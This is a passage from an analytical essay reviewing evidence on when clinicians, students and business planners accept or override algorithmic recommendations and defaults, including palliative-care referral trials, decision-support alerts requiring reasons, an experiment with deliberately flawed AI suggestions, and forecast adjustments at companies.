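Clinicians opted out for only 31 of the 296 patients, while 99 of the other 265 patients declined the offer themselves. The clinicians' most common reason, given for 12 patients, was that the symptoms were not bad enough. For seven patients they said it was too early, and for another seven they named an obstacle particular to the patient. An algorithm is likely to miss obstacles of that kind. "Too early" is a more doubtful reason, because the default was partly meant to overcome the belief that palliative care is only for the last stage of an illness. The patients whom clinicians opted out did not differ meaningfully from the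 rest in their recorded characteristics. The clinicians may have known things that were not in the record, or they may have opted out fairly haphazardly, but 31 cases are too few to tell.

The low opt-out rate also depends on staff having checked the charts first. *Building a presence*, a study of palliative care services in six American health systems, reports that record-based algorithms tended to flag many patients whom reviewers then judged unsuitable, or who declined. If a hospital copied the default but dropped the chart review to save money, clinicians would receive more wrong recommendations, and each one they didn't answer would lead to a phone call to a patient. Some researchers avoid this by leaving out the default. In the trial described in *Impact of a machine learning algorithm on time to palliative care*, palliative care specialists review the 40 highest-scoring patients every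 week and can "snooze" anyone unsuitable for 90 days.

The nurse probably matters too. Under usual care, an oncologist has to identify the patient, raise a subject that many find awkward, and place the referral. The default relieved the oncologist of all three tasks. *A novel referral system to optimize timing to specialized palliative care* tested a digital tool that oncologists had to fill in themselves at each visit. Referral rates hardly changed, from 20% of patients before to 21% after, with 190 patients in each period. The comparison with Tennessee is loose, because that study compared two periods at a single centre where referrals were already more common. Still, the result fits the idea that a recommendation changes little if the clinician has to do all the work of following it.

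### Did the patients do better?

More conversations and referrals are an improvement only if they help the patients who receive them. All of these researchers also measured something other than the clinicians' behaviour, though not always what patients would care about most.

| Trial | What the default set in motion | Change in clinicians' behaviour or care received | What happened to patients |
|---|---|---|---|
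| Bachhuber and colleagues | A prescription for ten tablets | Prescriptions for ten or fewer up by 7.6 points | No significant change in clinic visits, emergency visits or hospital stays |
| Manz and colleagues, at 40 weeks | A text reminder | Conversations with high-risk patients up from 3.4% to 13.5% of encounters | Less cancer drug treatment just before death; no difference in intensive care, hospice use or deaths in hospital |
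| Parikh and colleagues | A phone call offering a visit | Palliative care visits at 43.9%, against 8.3% with usual care | Less cancer drug treatment just before death; no difference in quality of life, late hospice referral or survival |

The best argument for these defaults is that they promote palliative care, which improved patients' quality of life in earlier trials when it was given early. If a default gives similar patients the same care, their quality of life should improve too.

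The Tennessee trial found no clear benefit to patients. After 24 weeks, the two groups' ratings of their quality of life differed by half a point on a scale from 0 to 56, which was not statistically significant. Patients in the default group also felt no more "heard and understood". These results are weak evidence of no benefit, because about half of the follow-up answers were missing at 24 weeks. The survey also compared patients who had received palliative care at the default clinics with a random subset of patients at the others, which gives up some of the protection of randomising. Patients who came for a visit had only about three visits on average, while some earlier trials had provided up to six. A default may lead more patients to start palliative care without giving them the amount of care that had worked before.

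In both cancer studies, fewer patients in the default group received chemotherapy or similar treatment in the last 14 days of life. Guidelines regard treatment this late as a sign of poor care. In Tennessee, 6 of the 92 patients who died at the default clinics had received it (6.5%), against 14 of 87 at the others (16.1%). In Pennsylvania, the figures were 72 of 957 (7.5%) and 24 of 231 (10.4%).

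The Pennsylvania result is shakier than it looks. The odds of late treatment under the new system were 0.25 times the odds under usual care according to the adjusted analysis. Calculated directly from the counts, the ratio is

(72 ÷ 885) ÷ (24 ÷ 207) ≈ 0.70

Most of the apparent effect therefore comes from the adjustment for clinic and calendar period. A stepped-wedge trial needs this adjustment, but here it depends on just 24 treated patients in the comparison group. Among the high-risk patients, for whom clinicians got the reminders, the rates were 7.2% and 8.3%, and the adjusted difference was not statistically significant. A modest reduction is plausible, since two separate trials had results in the same direction.

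Whether reducing treatment is a better decision depends on the patient. Nobody knows in advance which two weeks will be the last, and some people who understand their prognosis want to continue treatment. The conversations are supposed to match treatment to patients' wishes, but neither team measured whether they did. Manz and colleagues also did not measure quality of life.

A conversation about priorities also does little harm to a patient who turns out to have years to live, so a default that includes too many people is tolerable. Using the same design for a risky drug or an operation would require much better evidence that clinicians opt out when they should.

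### Text and labels that a model fills in

Clinicians reject a preset entry far more often when it is a draft. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of the replies drafted for them to patients' messages. Better instructions to the model raised the figure from 12% to 20%, so part of the earlier rejection was probably a reasonable response to poor drafts. The model also drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that clinicians never answered, which gave them more to review.

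The time savings seem small. Clinicians at New York University answered about 20 seconds (7%) faster with an AI draft, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*, and checking and editing may cancel that out. A Dartmouth study used 146,000 real conversations to compare drafts with what physicians would have written. Shryock reports in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* that the drafts were often too long, left out follow-up questions and contained inaccurate medical details that a physician had to catch.

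Asking physicians whether they catch errors is a poor way to find out, because they can report only the errors they notice. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed British general practitioners, 141 of whom were using software that drafts notes from a consultation. Of those 141, 44% said they found errors in 10–30% of the notes. While 41% corrected nearly all of their notes, 16% corrected a tenth or fewer. To count the errors that doctors miss, researchers need material whose errors they already know.

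In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) asked 18 people with clinical training, 14 of them still at medical school, to mark every medical term in a set of patient notes and attach the right label from a vocabulary of more than 400,000. The task is difficult because abbreviations can be ambiguous. "MS", for example, can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis, mental status or medical student. For some participants, the software had already marked about three quarters of the terms and proposed a label for each, and 15% of those labels were wrong. Participants could accept a suggestion with one click, change it or delete it.

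Participants handled the suggestions reasonably well. They accepted more than 99% of the correct labels, and the typical participant accepted 17% of the wrong ones. That 17% figure ranged from 8% to 58% across individuals and had little to do with how well they did the task without help. Some wrong labels were accepted by most participants. For example, ten accepted "persistence", meaning mental perseverance, as a label for a patient's persistent cough. Flagging the software's low-confidence suggestions made no noticeable difference.

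More troublingly, participants with suggestions found only 58% of the terms that the software had left unmarked, while participants without suggestions found 74%. The group without suggestions had just three people, but the participants' own earlier work supports the result. Compared with a first round in which nobody had suggestions, those who then received them found 12 percentage points fewer of the unmarked terms, while the others found 4 points more. Yet in the exit survey, everyone who had received suggestions said that these made the remaining terms easier to find.

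Counting overrides would not reveal this loss, because the participants made errors of omission and had no suggestion to override. Their overall results were still slightly better than those of people working without suggestions, since the software caught many terms that people overlook. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how the labels will be used. Levy and colleagues worry most about using them to train the next version of the software, which would then learn not to mark the terms the earlier version had missed.

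By contrast, the oncologists in Pennsylvania held more conversations even with patients who were not on the list, possibly because their weekly email counted every conversation and so gave them an incentive to look beyond it. The annotators received feedback only during their training.

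## Does having to give a reason lead to better overrides?

Two of the studies described so far also asked people to explain their decisions. Goodwin's forecasters became more accurate when they had to record why they were changing the statistical forecast, and the researchers in Tennessee asked oncologists who declined a referral to give a reason. Requiring a reason can change behaviour in several ways, some of which don't depend on whether the reason is good.

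### Four things a required reason might do

The most obvious way that requiring a reason could affect overrides is by adding effort. If effort is all that matters, good and bad overrides should both become rarer. The effect should shrink if people can choose a reason from a menu with one click. It should disappear if they also have to write a sentence to accept the forecast, because both choices then take the same effort.

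Having to give a reason may also make people reflect. If it does, the overrides it prevents should be mainly bad ones, and people should take longer to decide. Reflection can also improve decisions to accept a recommendation, since a planner who has to explain why 1,400 is right may remember the supermarket's letter.

Requiring a reason may also affect overrides because someone else might read it. A manager who reviews the log in March can ask about a change made in January, which gives people a motive to avoid changes they can't defend, even though some of those changes would be right. A hunch that a product is going out of fashion may be correct but look weak in writing, whereas "expected promotion" looks respectable even when no promotion is coming. If the prospect of review causes the effect, it should grow when people know that a colleague reads the reasons and fade when they discover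 that nobody does.

The reasons can also show a company how to improve its forecasts. If ten planners write that a customer has cancelled, the company learns that its software needs the cancellation notices. Overrides fall only some months later, because the improved forecasts need fewer corrections. This works only if the reasons are honest and specific, and if somebody acts on them.

Effort, reflection and exposure can all make people follow recommendations more often, so researchers cannot tell which one is responsible from that frequency alone. They also need to know which recommendations were wrong.

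### An odds ratio of 11

Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where computerised decision support has existed for decades. These systems apply rules or a model to a patient's record and recommend an action, such as ordering a test or avoiding a combination of drugs. Some let the clinician override the advice without explanation, while others ask for a reason.

Kawamoto, Houlihan and colleagues (2005), in *Improving clinical practice using clinical decision support systems*, reviewed 70 randomised trials and checked each system for 15 features. Systems that asked clinicians to record a reason for not following the advice had a success rate 41 percentage points higher than those that did not (95% confidence interval 19 to 54). When the researchers analysed the features together, however, a required reason was not among the four that independently predicted success. They still recommended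 requiring a reason because they also found direct experimental support for it.

In *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems*, Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues (2013) analysed 162 randomised trials that compared care with and without a decision support system. They counted 94 of the systems (58%) as effective. To limit chance findings, they chose in advance the six features they thought most likely to matter. Four remained in the final model, which used the 150 trials with enough data. In that model, systems that required a reason for overriding advice had 11.23 times the odds of success of systems that did not (95% interval 1.98 to 63.72).

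Odds are successes divided by failures. If half of all systems without a required reason succeed, their odds are 1 to 1. An odds ratio of 11.23 would raise the odds to 11.23 to 1, so 92% of systems with a required reason would succeed. The interval around that figure runs from 66% to 98%, so the trials are compatible with anything from a useful feature to one that almost guarantees success.

The interval is probably so wide because few systems required a reason and hardly any of those failed. In a simple comparison, the uncertainty of an odds ratio depends on the sum

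1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d

where the letters stand for the numbers of successes and failures with the feature and without it. The smallest of the four numbers matters most. Working backwards from the published interval gives a sum of about 0.78, which would fit only one or two failures among the systems that required a reason. This is a rough guide, since the published estimate also adjusts for other features. But if two or three more of those systems had failed, the odds ratio might have been less than half as large.

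The comparison between features is also observational. The trials randomised clinicians or patients to have a system or not, but none randomised whether the system required a reason. A hospital may well ask for reasons only where it trusts the rule and has the staff to support it, and then the quality of the rule or the staff could explain the success. Roshanov and colleagues could not measure leadership, training or ease of use, and they warn against reading their results as if they came from head-to-head trials.

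Results for another feature show how unreliable such comparisons can be. Kawamoto and colleagues found that the success rate was 37 percentage points higher for systems built into the electronic record or ordering software than for stand-alone ones. Roshanov and colleagues found that systems presenting advice within that software were less likely to succeed, with an odds ratio of 0.37. They reasonably attribute part of the disagreement to the small sample Kawamoto and colleagues used, which had 71 comparisons and only 23 failures for testing 15 features. A stricter standard of ten failures per feature would have required about 460 studies. Even so, a finding that can reverse when researchers add trials and change the model is a weak basis for designing a screen.

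The definition of success is another problem. A system counted as effective if it produced a statistically significant improvement in the trial's main outcome, or in at least half of the outcomes if there were several. A system that raised the rate of recommended care from 40% to 42% could therefore pass in a very large trial, while one that raised it from 40% to 50% could fail in a small trial. The outcome was often whether clinicians did what the system recommended, so a system could count as a success even if requiring a reason intimidated doctors into following every recommendation, including the wrong ones. In the underlying reviews, only 15–31% of the trials that measured patients' health found an improvement, compared with 52–64% of those that measured the process of care.

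*Computerized decision support for antimicrobial prescribing*, a 2025 guide for the hospital staff who oversee antibiotic use, repeats the finding that more successful systems tended to require a justification for overrides.

### The same system with and without the requirement

A better test gives everyone the same decision support and requires only some people to respond to it. Van de Velde, Heselmans and colleagues (2018) collected 66 trials that compared versions of decision support in this way in *A systematic review of trials evaluating success factors of interventions*. In the single trial that met their strictest criteria on this question, requiring a response changed the share of patients who received recommended care by 0.1 percentage points. In three other trials, the median change was a fall of 2 points (interquartile range −2.9 to 8.0). Van de Velde and colleagues conclude that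 the requirement may make little or no difference, but they rate the certainty of the evidence as low.

They suggest two explanations for the contrast with the earlier reviews. The reviews included different studies, and successful systems often combine several features, so the effect of one feature can be mistaken for the effect of another. The head-to-head trials avoid this confusion between features, but four small comparisons cannot rule out a worthwhile effect. "Requiring a response" is also a broader category than requiring a reason, and could include clicking a button to confirm having read the advice.

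In one randomised trial at an academic primary care practice, requiring a very brief response from doctors increased their compliance with reminders. The doctors received computer-generated reminders about three cancer screening tests for 5,407 patients. Some teams also had to circle one of four answers: the test was done or ordered, it did not apply to this patient, the patient had refused, or it could wait until the next visit. These teams complied with 46% of reminders, compared with 38% for the others. The improvement was clear for stool tests and mammograms but not for cervical smears, and among doctors in training but not among senior doctors.

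Added effort is an unlikely explanation for this result, because circling "done" took as much work as circling "not applicable". More likely, having to answer stopped busy junior doctors from overlooking the reminder. If so, the result is weak evidence about what happens when a doctor has looked at a recommendation and wants to reject it.

Kwan, Lo and colleagues (2020), in *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*, measured how much each system improved care, rather than classifying it as a success or failure. Across 122 controlled trials with 1.2 million patients, decision support raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points on average. The improvement was 4.8 points larger in the 20 trials whose systems required clinicians to acknowledge the advice and record a reason than in the other trials (95% interval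 0.1 to 9.6).

An extra 4.8 points would nearly double the typical benefit, but the evidence for it is fragile. The interval barely excludes zero. Kwan and colleagues tested 28 characteristics of systems and trials one at a time, and with that many tests, one or two should reach this level of significance by chance. When they combined the promising characteristics in one model, the requirement to give a reason dropped out. Like Roshanov and colleagues, they compared systems that differed in many other ways.

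The three reviews fit together reasonably well if requiring a reason raises compliance by a few points in some settings and by nothing in others. They give no support to the idea that it transforms a system, which is how a reader might understand an odds ratio of 11. Nor do they show that patients benefit. In the 30 trials that reported yes-or-no clinical results, such as whether patients reached a target blood pressure, decision support of any kind brought a median improvement of 0.3 percentage points. (The 2025 guide for antibiotic staff gives this figure as 3%, ten times too high.)

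### Justifying an antibiotic

Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for illnesses that antibiotics cannot cure, so there are many bad decisions for a prompt to prevent. In a randomised trial, *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker, Linder and colleagues, 2016) tested a requirement that applied only when a doctor ordered an antibiotic that the guidelines advised against. The software displayed the guidance and asked for a written justification, which went into the patient's record. The trial also tested suggesting alternative treatments and comparing doctors with their peers.

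*The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, a systematic review from 2020, reports that inappropriate prescribing fell by 7.0 percentage points more with the justification requirement than without it (95% interval 2.9 to 9.1). An earlier pilot by the same team had found no significant effect (odds ratio 0.98, interval 0.42 to 2.29), but the interval was wide enough that the pilot could have missed a large effect in either direction.

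After the practices switched the prompts off, most of their advantage over the control practices disappeared, according to a follow-up by the same team a year later. This is evidence against the idea that writing justifications teaches doctors a lasting habit. The prompts may instead have worked because writing a reason takes effort, because someone might review it, or because doctors need a prompt each time to reflect. All three explanations fit the result, since each influence would end with the requirement. A company that removes the reason box after a successful trial should probably expect the old overrides to return.

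Part of the explanation is plausibly that colleagues can read what a doctor writes in a patient's record. *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing* (2026), a review of randomised trials in children's care, found that interventions using accountability and performance feedback reduced inappropriate prescribing more consistently than stand-alone digital tools did. However, these interventions also differ in other ways, so the review cannot show how much it matters that doctors expect a colleague to read their reasons. To test this, researchers would have to ask two groups of doctors for the same sentence of justification and tell only one group that a colleague will read it.

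Meeker and colleagues' main outcome counts prescriptions that the guidelines advised against, so it shows that bad overrides fell but not whether the prompt also deterred doctors from treating a few patients who needed an antibiotic despite the guidelines. Return visits offer some indirect evidence, since untreated patients would tend to come back. 2 Minute Medicine's *Behavioral interventions reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescription* reports that return visits rose only modestly in the practices that combined the justification with the peer comparison. It also notes that each group contained only about four to seven practices, which limits how far the result extends to other clinics.

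### When the requirement becomes a barrier

A trial by Strom and colleagues (2010), described by Roshanov and colleagues, shows the danger of making an override too difficult. The software warned doctors who were about to combine warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can strengthen warfarin's effect and cause bleeding. To continue on screen, a doctor had to enter one particular diagnosis, a type of pneumonia that the antibiotic treats, and confirm that the patient still had it. Doctors with any other reason had to contact the pharmacist. Doctors in the control group got no alert, but pharmacists phoned them to recommend stopping the combination.

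Doctors did not go ahead with the order in 57% of cases with the alert, compared with 13% in the control group. The researchers nevertheless stopped the trial early because the alert had inappropriately delayed treatment for four patients, two of whom had waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin.

The 57% measures how powerful the alert was. It doesn't show whether the alert did more good than harm overall, because it combines orders that doctors were right to cancel with orders that their patients needed. A patient with a dangerous infection or clot can come to harm quickly, and the researchers judged that they should not continue, though four delays might be acceptable if the alert had prevented many serious bleeds.

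The alert was close to a hard stop because it accepted only one reason on screen, and any other good reason required a phone call. The soup company would make the same mistake if its menu offered only "promotion" and a planner who knew about the supermarket had to ask a supervisor for approval. She might give up and leave the 1,400 unchanged, or tick "promotion" to get past the screen. A menu needs a free-text option for reasons its designers did not foresee, and urgent cases need a way to override the recommendation that does not depend on someone answering the phone.

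Even a mild requirement can do harm if it appears too often. Clinicians who see many irrelevant warnings begin to ignore all of them, which is called alert fatigue. Roshanov and colleagues cite estimates that clinicians override as many as 96% of alerts, most commonly because the alerts are irrelevant, trivial or repeated. Given those reasons, most of these overrides may well be good decisions.

Requiring a reason for overriding alerts of this quality would not be worthwhile. Suppose that a system raises 100 alerts, of which only 10 are right, and that a doctor overrides all 90 false alarms and 6 of the 10 correct alerts. If the text box works only by adding effort and deters one override in ten, she will follow 9 false alarms and fewer than one additional correct alert. Giving reasons for the remaining overrides, at ten seconds each, will also take her over 14 minutes. The requirement could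 do better if it made her think, but even if she then judged every alert perfectly, she would follow only 6 more correct alerts.

Roshanov and colleagues also warn that requiring a reason can frustrate physicians, and that it becomes dangerous when physicians accept recommendations just to avoid explaining themselves. They advise asking for justification only when clinicians override important, high-quality alerts. They also cite one group's estimate that hospitals could eliminate up to a third of the drug interaction alerts that interrupt clinicians if staff agreed on which ones mattered.

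Only 19 of the 129 decision support trials in Kwan and colleagues' review mentioned alert fatigue in connection with the system's design. Those trials did not show clearly larger effects, and neither did trials of systems whose alerts required a response before the user could continue working, so the review offers little guidance on how intrusive an alert should be. Kwan and colleagues also point out that an alert can fail to address the doctor's main concern. A doctor who fears undertreating an infection in a patient who is getting sicker will have little interest in a pop-up that lists the approved uses of a powerful antibiotic, and she is likely to click through it whether or not it asks for a reason.

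### Asking for a reason either way

A one-sided requirement, where people must explain only rejections, makes following the recommendation less work than rejecting it. A two-sided requirement removes this difference because people must also give a reason for accepting.

Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, tested a two-sided requirement in a data science course at an American university. Students wrote a short proposal for a data analysis, and the language model GPT-4.1 then suggested eight revisions to each draft. The researchers had instructed the model to make four suggestions sound and four flawed. The flawed ones cited an invented or misapplied theory with made-up references, proposed an irrelevant data source, misinterpreted possible results, or recommended the wrong structure for a proposal. Students saw an on-screen note that AI content can include mistakes.

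The main comparison involved 129 students. All of them accepted or rejected each suggestion separately, and 64 also had to write a brief reason for every decision.

| Share of suggestions that students accepted | No reason required | Reason required for accepting and rejecting |
|---|---|---|
| Sound suggestions | 81% | 86% |
| Flawed suggestions | 65% | 41% |

Having to give reasons raised the share of flawed suggestions that students rejected from 35% to 59%. Acceptance fell significantly for each of the four types of flaw. The share of sound suggestions that students rejected went from 19% to 14%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

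This is the pattern we would expect if giving reasons made students reflect. Effort alone would not easily explain it, because students had to write a sentence whichever way they decided. Tao and colleagues also found some evidence that extra clicks have little effect. In another group, students could accept all eight suggestions at once, and 32% did. Among students who had to decide on each suggestion separately but without giving reasons, 31% accepted all eight. Among those who had to give reasons, 16% did, though the difference from 31% was not quite statistically significant.

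Another explanation may be that asking for a reason hinted to students that something was wrong with the suggestions. Tao and colleagues reply that suspicion alone should have made students reject more of the sound suggestions too, which did not happen. Their experiment also cannot separate the effect of giving a reason from the effect of the extra time it takes. A group that had to write something unrelated before each decision would have helped to separate the two effects.

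The benefit would be smaller in ordinary use, because half of the suggestions in the study were flawed, far more than a current model would normally produce. If only one in ten were flawed, the same 24-point drop in their acceptance would improve two or three decisions in every hundred, and the student would still have to write all hundred reasons. Tao and colleagues also did not assess whether the final proposals were better. However, the exercise was ungraded, and students might have taken more care if their reasons had counted towards a mark.

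Tao and colleagues had no group that had to justify only its rejections, so the experiment does not show whether requiring reasons for both accepting and rejecting suggestions is better than requiring them only for rejections. The answer probably depends on which mistake people are making. These students accepted about two thirds of the flawed suggestions when they did not have to give reasons, and requiring reasons only for rejections would probably have raised that share. A forecasting department whose planners keep adjusting good forecasts unnecessarily has the opposite problem, so there is a stronger case there for requiring reasons only for rejections.

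Writing reasons also takes time. A student can write eight in a few minutes, but a planner cannot explain every one of several hundred forecasts that she accepts. The soup company could ask for reasons for both accepting and overriding forecasts, but only on its largest orders, where a wrong forecast is most expensive. That would give some protection against careless acceptance without giving planners too much paperwork.

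### What people write in the box

The students' reasons were often poor. When they accepted a flawed suggestion, their most common explanation was a vague endorsement such as "worth adding". Others applied a general rule without considering the specific case, such as one student who accepted the made-up theory because "extra evidence always nice". Some repeated the benefits described in the model's output. Reasons for rejecting suggestions could be just as poor, and some students gave the same answer, "Not really necessary", for every flawed suggestion.

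Students could also reach the right decision for the wrong reason. Among those who rejected the made-up theory, 24 said that it contradicted their hypothesis or was irrelevant to it, and 18 of them gave no other objection. Only 14 responses said that the theory might be false or its sources invented. Some of the students who objected to the contradiction seemed to believe that a proposal should not mention opposing arguments at all, which would lead them to reject good suggestions elsewhere.

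These weak reasons went with much better decisions. Stopping to write may have helped, even if students then put down the first thing that came to mind. A short answer can also follow careful thought. Either way, a manager who reads the log should not judge an override by how thin or fluent the written reason is.

Poor reasons are a more serious problem for anyone who uses them to repair the algorithm. A developer who read only the students' explanations would conclude that the model needed to tailor its theories more closely to each student's argument. In fact, the model had invented the theories, and tailoring them would have made them more persuasive.

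Simple categories can be more useful when designers know in advance what might be wrong. In the cancer screening trial, doctors marked 21% of the reminders as not applicable, because the electronic record lacked the necessary information, and another 10% as refused by the patient. The practice could reduce inapplicable reminders by improving its records, while refusals called for a conversation with the patient, not a software change. Doctors could also easily answer honestly, because the form presented all four answers as legitimate and each took a single pen stroke.

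Some people are also better able to give a good reason than others. Some of the students who recognised the invented theory did so because they already knew the research on learning. Tao and colleagues worry that requiring a reason may mostly help well-prepared people, and so widen the gap between them and everybody else. They could not test this, because the activity was anonymous and they had not measured what students knew beforehand. In a forecasting department, a new planner who can't think of a reason to enter may get used to accepting whatever the software proposes, at the stage of her career when she most needs to learn where it goes wrong.

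## What happens to overrides in forecasting departments, shops and warehouses?

In the companies researchers have studied, planners seldom get into the habit of accepting whatever the software proposes. Armstrong and Collopy (1998), in *Integration of Statistical Methods and Judgment for Time Series Forecasting*, cite a survey of forecasters at 96 American corporations. About 45% said they always adjusted their statistical forecasts, and only 9% said they never did.

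In most of these companies, software uses past sales to forecast next month's. A planner then changes the forecast or lets it stand, often after hearing from colleagues in sales and marketing, and the company makes or buys goods accordingly. In shops the software may also recommend an order or a price, and in a warehouse it may recommend which box a packer should use. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues describe how algorithms price most products at Zalando, a large European online retailer, while managers monitor and can override them. Managers may also override the timing of an order. Bauer Human-Centered AI Lab (2022) summarises a study in which store managers delayed orders that the software recommended, placed orders when it recommended none, and tended to inflate the quantities.

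Companies make thousands of these decisions and usually learn afterwards how much they sold, so researchers can often tell good overrides from bad ones.

### How to score a change

The basic method is to compare the error of the software's forecast with the error of the figure the planner put in its place. Forecasters call this "forecast value added" analysis, according to *Human judgment*, a textbook chapter. Suppose that the planner at the soup company changes the forecast three months in a row:

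| | Software's forecast | Planner's figure | Actual sales | Software's error | Planner's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1,400 | 1,000 | 1,050 | 350 | 50 |
| February | 1,400 | 1,450 | 1,380 | 20 | 70 |
| March | 1,400 | 2,000 | 1,600 | 200 | 400 |

In January the forecaster knew that the supermarket was dropping the soup. In February she raised the forecast slightly on a hunch, but sales were slightly below the software's forecast. In March she correctly expected a promotion to raise sales, but she predicted 600 extra cases and it brought 200.

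A change in the wrong direction always adds error, and a change in the right direction reduces error only if it is less than twice the size needed. In March, her change was three times the size needed. Two of her three changes therefore added error, but the total error over the three months still fell from 570 cases to 520 because the January change removed more error than the other two added.

Companies often express errors as a percentage of actual sales and average them, which gives the mean absolute percentage error. In this example the planner lowers it from 15.8% to 11.6%. Percentages make it easier to compare errors across products such as soup and shampoo, but they penalise forecasts that are too high more than those that are too low. A forecast of 1,400 when sales are 1,000 is 40% off, while a forecast of 1,000 when sales are 1,400 is only 29% off. A planner who tends to lower forecasts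 will look somewhat better on this measure than one who tends to raise them, even if both miss by the same number of cases.

### Small changes and hopeful ones

Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, evaluated changes to forecasts at four British-based companies: a retailer, a food company, a drug company and a maker of cleaning products. They collected over 60,000 forecasts, interviewed the forecasters, and sat in on the meetings where managers approved adjustments.

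On average, the companies adjusted 75% of their forecasts. The food company adjusted 91% and the retailer only about 8%, but the retailer's four forecasters had more than 26,000 forecasts to handle every week. The drug company held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of its managers' time. At the three companies other than the retailer, the adjustments lowered the mean percentage error by 3.6 percentage points.

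The benefit came mostly from large adjustments. Small ones made little difference to accuracy and sometimes reduced it. Fildes and Goodwin attribute this to people's reasons for making each kind. Planners tend to change a forecast drastically only when they have solid information about a coming event, because they will have to answer for the change if they are wrong. They often make small changes to hedge when their information is unreliable, or to show that they are doing their job. A consultant told the researchers that people in review meetings adjust more of the forecasts they see early on and fewer later, as they get tired.

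Downward adjustments also helped much more than upward ones. At the three companies, more than a third of the upward adjustments were in the wrong direction, like the planner's change in February. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, including the enthusiasm of colleagues in sales and marketing. They calculate that removing half of these wrong-direction increases would have improved accuracy by 7 points. Banning all increases while allowing decreases would have improved it by over 20 points, compared with the 3.6 the companies achieved. The percentage measure probably overstates the benefit of a ban, since it penalises high forecasts more heavily, but the count of wrong-direction changes does not depend on that measure. Fildes and Goodwin do not recommend a ban, because most companies need to be able to raise a forecast.

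Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) reported the same difference between upward and downward changes in a fuller statistical analysis, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) pooled around 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Upward changes were again more likely to make forecasts worse, while downward changes usually helped, especially large ones.

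However, large adjustments are not always based on good information. *Information use in supply chain forecasting* (Fildes, Goodwin and Önkal, 2015) cites a study by Trapero and colleagues of a household products manufacturer, where large adjustments for promotions seriously reduced accuracy. The forecasters knew about real promotions but misjudged their effects. In Fildes, Goodwin and Önkal's own experiment, participants consistently underestimated the effects of promotions, which is hard to reconcile with a general human tendency toward optimism. Participants in an experiment have no marketing colleagues to please, so the optimism in company forecasts may come partly from planners' work environment.

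The retailer's results show how scoring can go wrong. Its forecasters' upward adjustments raised the mean percentage error from 32% to 65%. But the forecasters were often estimating how much stock the shops would need to avoid running out, which is deliberately higher than the most likely level of sales. A forecaster who raised 500 units to 550 for this reason was estimating stock needs, so a gap between her figure and actual sales did not make it a bad forecast. The retailer had never defined which number it wanted or worked out how much a shortage cost compared with unsold stock. A screen with separate fields for expected sales and extra stock would let the company score each judgment against the right target.

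Fildes and Goodwin also advise companies never to adjust a forecast without recording an explicit reason. In their survey of 149 forecasters, 69% of companies claimed to record reasons, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively. They also give grounds for doubting that requiring a reason would by itself stop many bad adjustments, because forecasters readily found an explanation for every random swing in a sales graph. Forecasters might attribute a jump in sales to customers stocking up before a price rise, for example, and the lack of a similar jump the year before to high interest rates. Recorded reasons may be more useful afterwards, when the company can check which kinds of reason accompanied adjustments that improved the forecast.

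### Blocking the small changes

If small adjustments are mostly a waste of time, software could block them. Goodwin, Fildes and colleagues (2011) tested this in *Restrictiveness and guidance in support systems*, an experiment in which people received statistical forecasts for products with promotions. One version of the software blocked small adjustments, while another gave users guidance and left the decision to them.

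Neither version improved accuracy. The restriction reduced unnecessary adjustments, but it also deterred desirable ones and encouraged excessively large ones, which made the forecasts less accurate.

This could happen at the soup company. Suppose the screen rejects any change of less than 10%, or 140 cases, and the planner correctly expects a minor promotion to raise sales from the forecast 1,400 cases to 1,460. She can't enter 1,460, so she must either leave the forecast 60 cases too low or raise it to at least 1,540, which is 80 cases too high.

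The experiment also shows the danger of turning a pattern in company data into a rule. In the four companies, small adjustments did badly largely because people made them when they knew little. Requiring planners to make bigger adjustments does not give them more information. Blocking small adjustments could save time, but it cannot improve accuracy much, because a small adjustment cannot add much error.

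Guidance somewhat improved how people used the system, but they often ignored it and, surprisingly, found it less acceptable than the restriction. In Goodwin's earlier experiment, by contrast, requiring people to request a change explicitly improved accuracy. The requirement was the same for a change of 10 cases as for one of 500, so nobody could meet it by exaggerating the change.

Another approach is to ask the planner only for the part of the judgment she is good at. *Human judgment* describes a method, published by Brau and colleagues in 2023, in which forecasters tell the software that a special event such as a promotion is coming, and an algorithm estimates its effect. The forecasters do not change the forecast themselves. According to the chapter, this worked surprisingly well in a large retail setting. In March, the soup company's planner would have ticked "promotion" and the software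 would have estimated the extra sales from past promotions, which might have avoided her overestimate of 400 cases. The method is less promising for events without precedent. If the company has never lost a supermarket before, the software has no past cases to estimate from, so the planner needs to be able to enter a number.

### Stocking car parts

A company can measure the value of its staff's overrides by following some and ignoring others. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, did this with a chain that sells replacement car parts. The chain's software recommended removing slow-selling parts from particular stores, and its buyers, who decided what the stores stocked, could veto the removals. The buyers vetoed more than half of the recommendations (George Mason University, *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans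 Excel?*, 2021). For twelve months, across more than 30,000 products, the company followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in others chosen at random.

The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They raised it by more than 23% for parts that were new and still growing in sales, but lowered it for mature and declining parts, which made up the vast majority of the range.

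The buyers could learn about new parts from their suppliers, whom they talked to all the time. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually takes it to a dealership, which gets replacement parts directly from the original manufacturer. The manufacturer therefore learns which parts fail long before an independent shop sells any. The software had no access to what the buyers heard from suppliers. For a ten-year-old part, though, the sales history already contained most of what those conversations could have told them.

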